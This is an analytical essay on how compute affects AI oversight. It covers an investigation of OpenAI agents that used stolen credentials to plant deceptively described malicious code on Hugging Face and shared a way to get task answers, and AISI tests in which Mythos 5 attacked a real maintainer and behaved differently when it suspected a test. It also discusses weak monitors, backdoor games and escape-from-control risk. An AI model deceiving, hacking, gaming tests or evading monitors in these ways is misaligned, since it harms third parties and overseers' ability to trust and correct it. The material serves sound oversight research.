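About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the transcript reading. The others were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the ..." whose transcript it was reviewing.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that wrote this up didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have made the agent's behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit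 of the doubt because the other robbers approved of the plan.

Sol also made more ordinary mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt has half-jokingly called the whole effort a "slop-vestigation".

Whether more tokens would help depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that the model always excuses a share *s* of the misleading passages, however often it reads them, and that it misses each of the others with probability *m* on any one reading. After *n* separate readings, the share it has missed every time is

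$$s + (1 - s)\,m^n$$

If *s* is 10 per cent and *m* is 30 per cent (both invented), one reading misses 37 per cent of the passages and three readings miss about 12 per cent. Further readings add almost nothing, because the total can't fall below 10 per cent. Repetition removes careless errors but not those caused by a point of view that all the readings share. This is the same as antirez's argument about software flaws, except that here the model is limited by its bias as well as its intelligence.

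The bias matters most for one of the report's more reassuring findings, that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. That finding rests mainly on searches by Sol, and an overly charitable reader would be especially likely to miss deception. The investigators also didn't catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The obvious remedy is to add a model from another developer, which needn't take more compute. But OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, and competitors' models have problems too. Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Investigators could instead run an open-weight model on a machine at OpenAI's offices. It would probably be worse at reading the transcripts, but it would make different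 mistakes, and a person could check the passages where the two models disagreed.

Albergotti sees the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and thinks the idea "came up short". That is too harsh, since AI made it possible to reconstruct the attack. But he is right that the investigators lacked good tools, which is a different problem from lacking tokens.

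### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with them on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what they did and why, how they worked together, and whether they hid anything. The investigators could not examine the agents' earlier use of message boards, which went back to May, or how they broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

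The investigators also had no access to the research model that led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore couldn't put the model in new situations to see whether it would do something worse.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed details of how the research model was trained. The investigators say that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Outsiders can't check this, even with more compute, because they don't have the transcripts. The investigators also admit they knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of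 their decisions about drafting and redactions.

In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a hijacked German wiki. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI has a good case that it treated the investigators well. It let them in while its own inquiry was still going on, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. When they complained that the data was incomplete, OpenAI confirmed this with a bigger test than theirs and then gave them more data. It explained the dates by saying that agents first took control of one of its internal systems on 26 June and last seriously attacked Hugging Face on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*,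 the company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. OpenAI also admits in the report that it could have responded earlier. Wijk and colleagues call their investigation "an excellent precedent".

But OpenAI could have refused any of this, and then no amount of computing power would have helped the investigators. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, doesn't think trade secrets justify limiting access. Inspectors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, and Khlaaf thinks "it can be done for A.I. providers", as quoted by the AI Now Institute.

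## Government testing of frontier AI models

The investigators at OpenAI had six days and borrowed computing power. Some governments have set up permanent bodies to test AI models, ideally before companies release them. Britain's AISI, which ran many of the hacking tests described earlier, is probably the best equipped. In a job advertisement, it calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working to understand the risks of advanced AI.

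### How large the gap is

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

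At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is about $89 million. OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute, about 560 times as much. If AISI received all of the extra £120 million in a single year, OpenAI would spend about 200 times as much. The gap in compute spending is wider because AISI's budget also has to cover salaries, but AISI can use national supercomputers that the government pays for separately.

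The largest of these in use is Isambard-AI in Bristol. It cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, and has 5,444 H100 chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI a dedicated allocation on the national AI computers but gives no percentage. The table therefore compares Epoch AI's median estimates of the companies' compute with all of Isambard-AI, and with a tenth of it as an invented example of AISI's share.

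| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of all of Isambard-AI | Multiple of a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 320 | 3,200 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 290 | 2,900 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 220 | 2,200 |

Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI could have 230 to 400 times as much compute as Isambard-AI. The table leaves out a second national machine, Zenith in Cambridge, and the companies have certainly added chips since the end of 2025.

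AISI shares the national machines with scientists and businesses. In the three months to June 2026, start-ups asked for more than 67 million hours of chip time, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million hours in a year with every chip running constantly, so even a small guaranteed allocation is valuable.

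The government plans to expand the national AI computers twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. If that means twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI, they will have the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s, a sixteenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Official figures for testers elsewhere are less complete. The American tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers and policy specialists as well as technical experts. Neither figure covers computing power, so neither can be used to calculate a similar ratio.

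### What a test costs

A tester needs far fewer chips than a developer, because running a finished model takes much less compute than creating one. Breunig calculated that AISI's long hacking runs with Mythos Preview in April cost $12,500 each. One per cent of AISI's annual budget would pay for about 70 of them.

AISI also decides how many tokens a model may use during a test. OpenAI's roughly one million chips help its model at that point only through the training it has already had. The ratios in the table therefore overstate the disadvantage of a tester who only wants to run a model and see what it can do.

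But testers need to allow enough tokens, or they will underestimate the model. About 8 per cent of the tasks in one of AISI's hacking suites required a budget of at least 10 million tokens before any model could solve them, and some required as many as 50 million. A tight limit most affects results on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. It also hides some of the progress between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the growth in the length of hacking task that the best models can complete was about 60 per cent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

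A test that stops while the score is still rising gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Criminals or a foreign government with a larger computing budget could discover an ability the tester had reported as absent. AISI is trying to establhow large a budget has to be before a low score means the model is weak, and to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

Tests will cost more as models take on longer work. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. At Breunig's price for Mythos Preview, a billion tokens cost $125,000. Giving one model 100 week-long tasks and ten attempts at each would therefore cost $125 million, more than AISI's normal annual budget. Falling token prices will make each task cheaper to run, but tasks may lengthen as fast as prices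 fall.

Some governments may be tempted to let AI companies pay for testing. The British package that included £120 million for AISI also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab won't be inspecting either company, so the credits create less of a conflict of interest than OpenAI's credits did for its investigators. AISI would have more reason to refuse such a gift because it tests the companies' models.

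### What a tester can't repeat

A test can show that a model does something without showing why. The best way to find the cause would be to retrain the model with one thing changed, such as a set of examples or a reward, and see whether the behaviour disappears. AISI can't afford to do this with a frontier model.

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run project might get 40 per cent of that in practice. On those assumptions, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the largest have probably exceeded, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for

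$$\frac{10^{26}}{5{,}444 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or nearly a year and a half. Half of OpenAI's chips could do it in a little over three days, if they could all work on one job. A proper experiment would need several runs, and by the time AISI had finished the first one the model would be obsolete.

AISI ran into this limit when it investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's software project during a test in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They add that checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

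Testers can also learn about causes in ways that take less compute. A tester can train small models and hope that large ones behave similarly, though some behaviour may appear only in large ones. A developer could also give the tester copies of a model saved at different points in training. The tester could then find out roughly when a behaviour appeared, without having to train a model. This would take little compute, but the developer would have to agree to it.

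### Two effects of cheaper training

The falling cost of training a model to a given standard will only partly solve the tester's problem, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Costs are falling because chips do more work for the same money and better algorithms need less of that work. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

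As training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore still reach each new ability first, even as older abilities spread to everyone else.

If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year and a company spends *R* times as much on training as a tester, the tester will need

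$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years to match the model that the company can train today. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together, these make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. A tester with all of Isambard-AI, facing a company with 320 times as much compute, would then be about four and a half years behind. With a tenth of the machine it would be more than six years behind. The estimates come from older hardware and simpler models, so the true figures could be quite different.

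The calculation, like the basic model of Pilz and colleagues, assumes that the tester can use only models it has trained itself. But AISI can also use open-weight models from companies with far larger budgets. On its narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. So within months of a closed model's release, a tester can get an open-weight model with similar abilities, run it privately and change it however it likes.

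The drawback of the access effect is that everyone else can do the same. A tester might persuade three or four companies to guard a dangerous ability, but not everyone who downloads a model. Testing the leading closed models still gives some warning, because their abilities tend to appear in open ones soon afterwards. On those hacking tasks, the warning lasted about four months, which may be long enough to fix some software but is probably too short to pass a law.

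Because of the performance effect, a government tester depends on the companies for its first look at any new capability. Pilz and colleagues therefore think it particularly important that the biggest spenders test their models for new dangers and share what they learn. Even an honest developer may miss some dangers, so an early look by outsiders is still useful.

Pilz and colleagues describe how the leaders' advantage depends on the task. If performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, smaller players catch up because the leaders can't improve any further. But where people gain only by beating an opponent, as in some kinds of trading, even a slightly better model can be worth a great deal. Checking whether a model can solve a fixed set of problems is like the first case, while designing a test that a clever model mistakes for real life may be more like the second.

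### When the model knows it is a test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model was far better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested (Transformer, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*). The company later found that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Mythos privately considered the possibility that it was being tested (Institute for Security and Technology, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

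The July incident shows how this makes tests hard to interpret. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

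Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" invented for the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether evidence to the contrary would have stopped it. They gave the model the same summary of its work that it had just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm.

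When asked, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise once about four pieces of evidence had been added. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 pieces, so an overseer who had only asked it questions would have been falsely reassured. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added.

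The reasons it gave for thinking the maintainer was fake were often poor. For instance, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the view that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning could mislead an AI monitor that reads it, because it makes the attack sound harmless.

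Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be under test, and the researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. They found the same pattern in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, where newer Claude models more often said that they might be under test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the first experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

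Suppose that a model recognises a share *q* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, and that in the rest it misbehaves at the same rate *m* as it would in real use. The tester then sees misbehaviour at the rate

$$o = (1 - q)\,m$$

Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The newer model may behave better, or it may just recognise tests more often. If the earlier model never recognised a test, the same drop would appear if the newer one recognised 62.5 per cent of tests, avoided harmful actions in those, and otherwise behaved no better.

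Running the test 10,000 times instead of 100 would measure *o* very precisely but would not separate *q* from *m*. The tester can exclude runs in which the model mentions a test, so it helps that AISI could read the models' full reasoning, which companies usually don't show to customers. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

More compute could help a tester build more convincing simulations, with realistic files, replies and delays. AISI is working on this. But the developer can use its compute to train a model that is better at detecting odd details, and may do so unintentionally because that skill is useful in most jobs. The best material for a realistic test would be the companies' records of how people use their models, which AISI would have to request.

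A model that suspects a test doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation and behaved worse. AISI recommends taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model calls the situation unreal, because some models make the same remark in real use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, since the suspicion might be the reason for it. In November 2026 AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

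### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators had met this problem before in diesel cars. From 2009, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and much less well on the road.

The people who exposed this cheating found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, believed that American diesels were cleaner than European ones and wanted measurements to prove it. It gave a small team at West Virginia University a grant, usually reported as about $50,000. The team put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle.

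According to the university's May 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

Volkswagen spent the next year blaming technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company on 18 September 2015. It recalled cars in December 2014 to fix the supposed faults. California's regulator tested the repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, found only a limited improvement, and kept testing until none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the two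 regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation.

The notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal use. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, about 56,000 times the grant.

Volkswagen could have outspent the university on everything, including computers, without changing the result once the instruments were in the car. Repeating the official test more often would not have helped the regulators, because the cars would have passed every time. Comparing the cars' behaviour in the test with their behaviour outside it exposed the software.

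The AI equivalent of a road test would be to watch models in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for moving toward this by having companies release models in stages, monitor them as they work, report incidents and renew their permission to operate. AISI's July test was partly a road test by accident, because the software project and its maintainer were real, and for that reason it revealed something alarming about Mythos 5. Nobody would want to repeat it deliberately, because an AI model let loose on the internet can attack a stranger, which is much worse than the little pollution a dirty car adds on a test drive.

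Measuring an AI model's conduct is also harder than measuring exhaust. Nitrogen oxides have a legal limit in grams per mile, but no instrument measures recklessness. The university could obtain a car and drive it anywhere, whereas the records of what a model does for its users belong to the developer and may be private. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, which left people and documents for prosecutors to find, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it.

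AISI also relies on agreements with developers and cannot keep a model off the market. The EPA had that power over cars in America, which finally made Volkswagen talk, and the European Commission can now restrict an AI model's access to the European market. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after the July incident, which may have been a sensible precaution. AISI did later study the model with access to its full reasoning, but only after it was on sale.

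## What decided the outcome in the seven cases

In five of the seven cases, the party being overseen had more compute or a better model than its overseer. It clearly did better than the overseer in only one of those five, the experiments with weaker overseers, where it did so in three of four games.

In the table, an experiment is a test that researchers set up and could repeat, a field result comes from real oversight or real use, and an analogy is a lesson drawn from a different kind of contest.

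| Case | Evidence | Who had more compute | Who did better | How much results rose with compute | Overseer's built-in advantage | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Experiments, some field results | Neither side consistently | Attackers, on undefended test networks; unclear in practice | A lot, up to the model's limit | Can fix flaws for good, but has to protect every system | Model quality; installing fixes |
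| Tax | Field results; experiments on models | Authorities, against small taxpayers; unclear against multinationals | Authorities, on wages and interest; planners, on some loopholes for years | Little once flagged cases outnumber staff | Large: compulsory disclosure and changes in the law | Follow-through |
| Stock-market surveillance | Field results; simulations of collusion | Trading firms | Unknown, because nobody can count undetected manipulation | Not measured | Large for data, small where the law requires intent | Complete data; proof of intent |
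| Weaker models overseeing stronger ones | Experiments, extended beyond the data | Evader had the better model; compute not measured | Evader in three games, about even in Debate | With capability: from nothing to a lot, depending on the game | Depends on the rules of the game | Design of the contest |
| Proof checking | Theorems and field results; analogy for regulation | Prover | Checker | Not at all for a false claim, unless the prover attacks the checker | Very large | Stating the claim precisely |
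| Investigation of OpenAI's agents | Field result | OpenAI | Investigators, on most of the questions they were allowed to ask | A lot, until nobody had time to read the output | Small: OpenAI chose what to share | Access; reading time |
| Government testing of AI models | Field results and experiments; analogy with Volkswagen | AI companies | Testers, on what models can do; unclear on how they behave | A lot for abilities, little for behaviour | Small for AISI, which relies on agreements | Test recognition; access |

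The column showing which side did better is the least reliable. Field results leave out evaders who were never caught, which makes overseers look better than they are. AISI's practice networks had no defenders, so those results favor attackers. The seven cases are also not a random sample, so counting each side's wins would prove little.

A stronger side can also win for reasons other than its strength. In Wargames, overseers had an estimated 9.4 per cent chance of winning against evaders 400 points more capable. But Engels and colleagues found that evaders' ratings in that game stayed mostly constant as their general ability rose. The overseers therefore probably had poor chances because of the game's rules and their own weakness, and a less capable evader would have done nearly as well.

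### Where compute matters most

Compute made the most difference where both sides were searching the same space and could easily recognise success. The search for software flaws meets both conditions. Breunig describes finding exploits as a "clearly defined, verifiable search problem", in which the attacker probes an existing system instead of building one. Breunig expects human input to limit how fast companies write software, and money to limit how well they secure it.

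In AISI's measurements, larger token budgets helped more on tasks with stronger feedback. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on software engineering tasks, where an agent can run its code to see whether it works. On the healthcare tasks, where feedback is weaker, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference.

Tax avoidance meets only one of the conditions. Planners and authorities search the same law, but neither can easily tell whether a scheme works. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models whether 36 known schemes achieved their goals under the law, both with and without an expert's legal analysis. Adding the analysis raised the number of schemes Claude 4 accepted from 22 to 33 but lowered the number Gemini 2.5 accepted from 31 to 27. A planner who relied on these models could use more compute to produce more schemes but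 would still not know which to sell.

In the Backdoor Code game, the evader had to write a hidden fault that worked, then get it past a reviewer. More capable evaders won more often, but only because more of their faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. Running the program shows whether a fault works, but it is hard to know in advance what a reviewer will spot. The extra ability therefore helped with the part of the job that had a clear test of success. This is one game with models that are now old, but its results agree with AISI's.

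Comparing the two sides' compute is also less informative when they use it for different jobs. Attackers and defenders use tokens for much the same work on the same code. But Navinder Sarao needed only an ordinary computer to place misleading orders, while the regulators' database has to process about 610 billion records a day. The regulators' far larger computing bill didn't mean they were winning, and a trading firm with faster machines can't necessarily hide from regulators.

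### Where other things matter more

A large lead in compute does little to help an evader if the overseer can check an answer with much less compute than it took to produce. Freivalds' check is the clearest example, but the method doesn't have to be mathematical. The investigators at OpenAI traced a random sample of 100 messages and could tell from it that the agents in their final set of transcripts had written nearly all of the messages on the board.

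Most oversight has several stages. An overseer has to see the relevant records, spot the violation, prove it to the standard the law requires, and then do something about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gets through these stages 50, 40, 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting through all four is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.06$$

or 6 per cent. If unlimited compute let it spot every violation in the records it could see, the chance would rise to 15 per cent and stop there. Returns to compute can therefore be high in detection and low in the contest as a whole.

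Overseers ran into difficulty at different stages in different cases. The outside investigators didn't have the access they needed to examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and a faster model wouldn't have given them permission. They would have needed to check whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In stock-market cases, the difficult stage is often proving intent. In the Indian tax study, the authority identified ghost firms accurately but collected little extra money from them.

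An overseer that sets the rules can sometimes remove a stage of its own work. Employers report wages to the tax authority, so the authority doesn't have to search for them. If legislators made firms liable for the effects of their trading programs, regulators would no longer have to prove what anyone intended. Such rules raise the overseer's chances however much each side spends on compute.

AI can help overseers at every stage, as defenders of the compute argument could point out, but it can also help evaders at the later ones. The IRS is trying out an agent that assembles fraud cases, and the investigators used computation to estimate when the agents had acted. On the evaders' side, people have flooded the IRS with AI-written comments on its proposed rules, and a prover can bury a mathematical claim under thousands of lines of definitions. Neither tactic hides anything, but both use up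 readers' time. Nobody has measured how much evaders could gain this way, but they may gain more from it than from hiding better.

### Better models or more runs?

An overseer or evader can use extra inference compute for one long attempt or many short ones. A long attempt lets the model explore and correct its mistakes, while many short attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. How the compute is divided can matter as much as the total. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones, its 32-step practice network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would all have failed despite using 30 million in total.

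More runs also can't make up for a model that lacks the necessary ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's graph for that network, where older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. This supports antirez's view that a model's intelligence eventually becomes the limit.

AISI's figures suggest that a twentyfold increase in tokens improved the best models' hacking performance by roughly as much as 13 months of model progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It had held the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task, so the gain came from better models, not larger budgets. For the best models, the twentyfold increase in tokens later raised the length from about two hours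 to 14, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the earlier rate. The same gain from better models would probably take less time now, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. An overseer might therefore catch more by running an older model alongside the newest one than by running the newest one twice.

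Model quality also limited the OpenAI investigation. Wijk and colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the mistakes their AI analysts made. Rereading the same transcripts wouldn't have given the analysts the better judgement they needed.

All this favours model quality over the number of runs. The best argument that more compute still wins is that developers use it to make better models, and the exam results from Mertens and colleagues support this. The hacking tasks also doubled in length every 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase each year, while the compute behind the largest training runs grew about fivefold. The two rates are close, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, since data and training methods were also improving. Better methods partly depend on compute, though, because researchers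 need it to run the experiments behind them.

The reply is right about how developers get better models, but a developer's training compute gives an overseer or evader an advantage only if the other side can't use an equally good model. In hacking, such an advantage has been brief. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July AISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had also finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was much less reliable and had finished it in 1 of 10. An attacker or defender without early access to Mythos Preview therefore had to wait about three months for a comparable model.

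The reply is most convincing when the overseen party is a frontier AI company that keeps its best model to itself, because government testers may then have no equally good model to help them. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, as newer Claude models seem to be, and this makes the testers' results less reliable. In the basic contest model, the overseer's built-in advantage is separate from compute, but here a company's training compute can reduce that advantage, even unintentionally.

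### Many chances to catch someone

An overseer that loses most individual contests may still catch most persistent offenders. Suppose that a firm breaks a rule 50 times and that each violation has a 5 per cent chance of detection, independent of the others. The chance that the overseer detects at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

or about 92 per cent. If the firm used better AI to halve the chance of detection to 2.5 per cent, the overseer would still catch it 72 per cent of the time. One detection may be enough to expose the rest, because investigators can go back through old records, as American prosecutors did with Sarao's orders.

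The same arithmetic helps any party that needs to succeed only once. A hacker with a 5 per cent chance per attempt and 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of breaking in at least once. But each attempt uses compute, so a hacker with more compute can make more attempts and is more likely to succeed. A habitual tax evader, by contrast, gives the authority another chance to catch them with each false return.

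The calculation fails if one method of evasion defeats every check. Suppose half of all offending firms have found a trick that the overseer's check never detects, while the others face a 10 per cent chance of detection with each violation. The average chance is still 5 per cent. But after 50 violations each, the overseer will have caught nearly all the firms without the trick and none of those with it. That is about 50 per cent of the total, compared with 92 per cent if every firm faced a 5 per cent chance, and another thousand violations would hardly raise the share caught.

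Volkswagen's test-recognising software was such a trick, because it would have defeated any number of laboratory tests.

AI agents may make this problem more common, because copies of the same model are likely to think of the same tricks and can pass them on. Within an hour of the main message board's creation, one of OpenAI's agents suggested a way to work out the right answer to any of their tasks, and another later confirmed that it worked. Overseers who use many copies of one model have a similar weakness, since all the copies may overlook the same thing.

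Adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the old one. If the overseer in the example added a check with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the trick at each violation, it would catch 92 per cent of the firms using the trick over 50 violations. Driving the Volkswagens on the road was a check of this kind, and it worked on the first few cars.

Repetition also doesn't help the overseer if a single undetected violation would be catastrophic, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. If each violation has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, an offender who never stops will commit an average of 19 violations before the one that the overseer catches.

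In such cases the overseer is the one that has to succeed every time. Even if it stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is about 39 per cent. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this danger by a half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that control has been lost. If a dangerous occasion arises at intervals of *τ* and oversight fails on each with probability *q*, the half-life is

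$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With a 1 per cent chance of failure on each occasion, the half-life is 69 occasions. That is about 16 months if an occasion arises every week, and nearly six years if one arises every month. Engels and colleagues think that good policy and system design could make such occasions much rarer, which would lengthen the half-life in time even if the overseer got no better at stopping each attempt.

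## What a large compute advantage would mean for governance

If regulated companies have far more compute than their overseers, a government can give the overseers more, change the rules so that compute matters less, or limit how companies use theirs. In the contest model, these options respectively raise the overseer's compute *C*, raise its built-in advantage *a*, and lower the compute *E* that a company can commit to evasion. Giving regulators more chips would not solve the problems that arise if the state is the side with far more compute, or if both sides rent their AI from the same few companies.

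### More compute for overseers

A government can build public computers and reserve part of them for its regulators, as Britain does for AISI. A regulator can run open-weight models on its own machines and use them to examine confidential records without sending the records to anyone else. But chips become obsolete quickly, and a closed model can run on a public computer only if its developer agrees. Money to buy tokens is more flexible, and a government could raise it through a levy on AI companies' spending on compute.

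At a rate of 0.1 per cent of compute spending, OpenAI would pay about $50 million a year. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic spend in proportion to the chips they used at the end of 2025, they would add about $80 million. The total would exceed AISI's present budget of about $89 million a year.

| Who pays | Yield of a 0.1% levy | Compared with AISI's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 million | 56% |
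| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | $130 million | 146% |

A levy that raised the larger sum would pay for the tokens in more than 300 investigations like the one at OpenAI. But OpenAI would still spend about 230 times the tester's enlarged budget on compute, compared with 560 times its budget now. If returns to compute matched the exponent of 0.34 from the exam results, and neither side had a built-in advantage, the tester's chance of beating a company that wanted to hide something would rise only from about 10 to 14 per cent.

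The tester also needs people who can use the results. The investigators at OpenAI ran out of time to read what their AI agents wrote, so much of the money might be better spent on staff.

The main objection to a levy is that a regulator funded by the industry may become too friendly to it, especially if the regulator's budget grows with the industry. Anthropic proposed a partial answer in June 2026, when it called for outside evaluators to be funded by government or from a common pool so that none depends on a single developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill. With a pool, no company can punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing its credits, as OpenAI could have done. But companies can still fight the levy together, as trading firms fought the fees for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Paying the levy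 into general tax revenue would protect it better, though legislators could then spend the money on something else.

### Legal access and sanctions

Legal access to a company's records costs a regulator much less than a data centre. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that sell general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can require a company to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to test it, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to make changes, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market.

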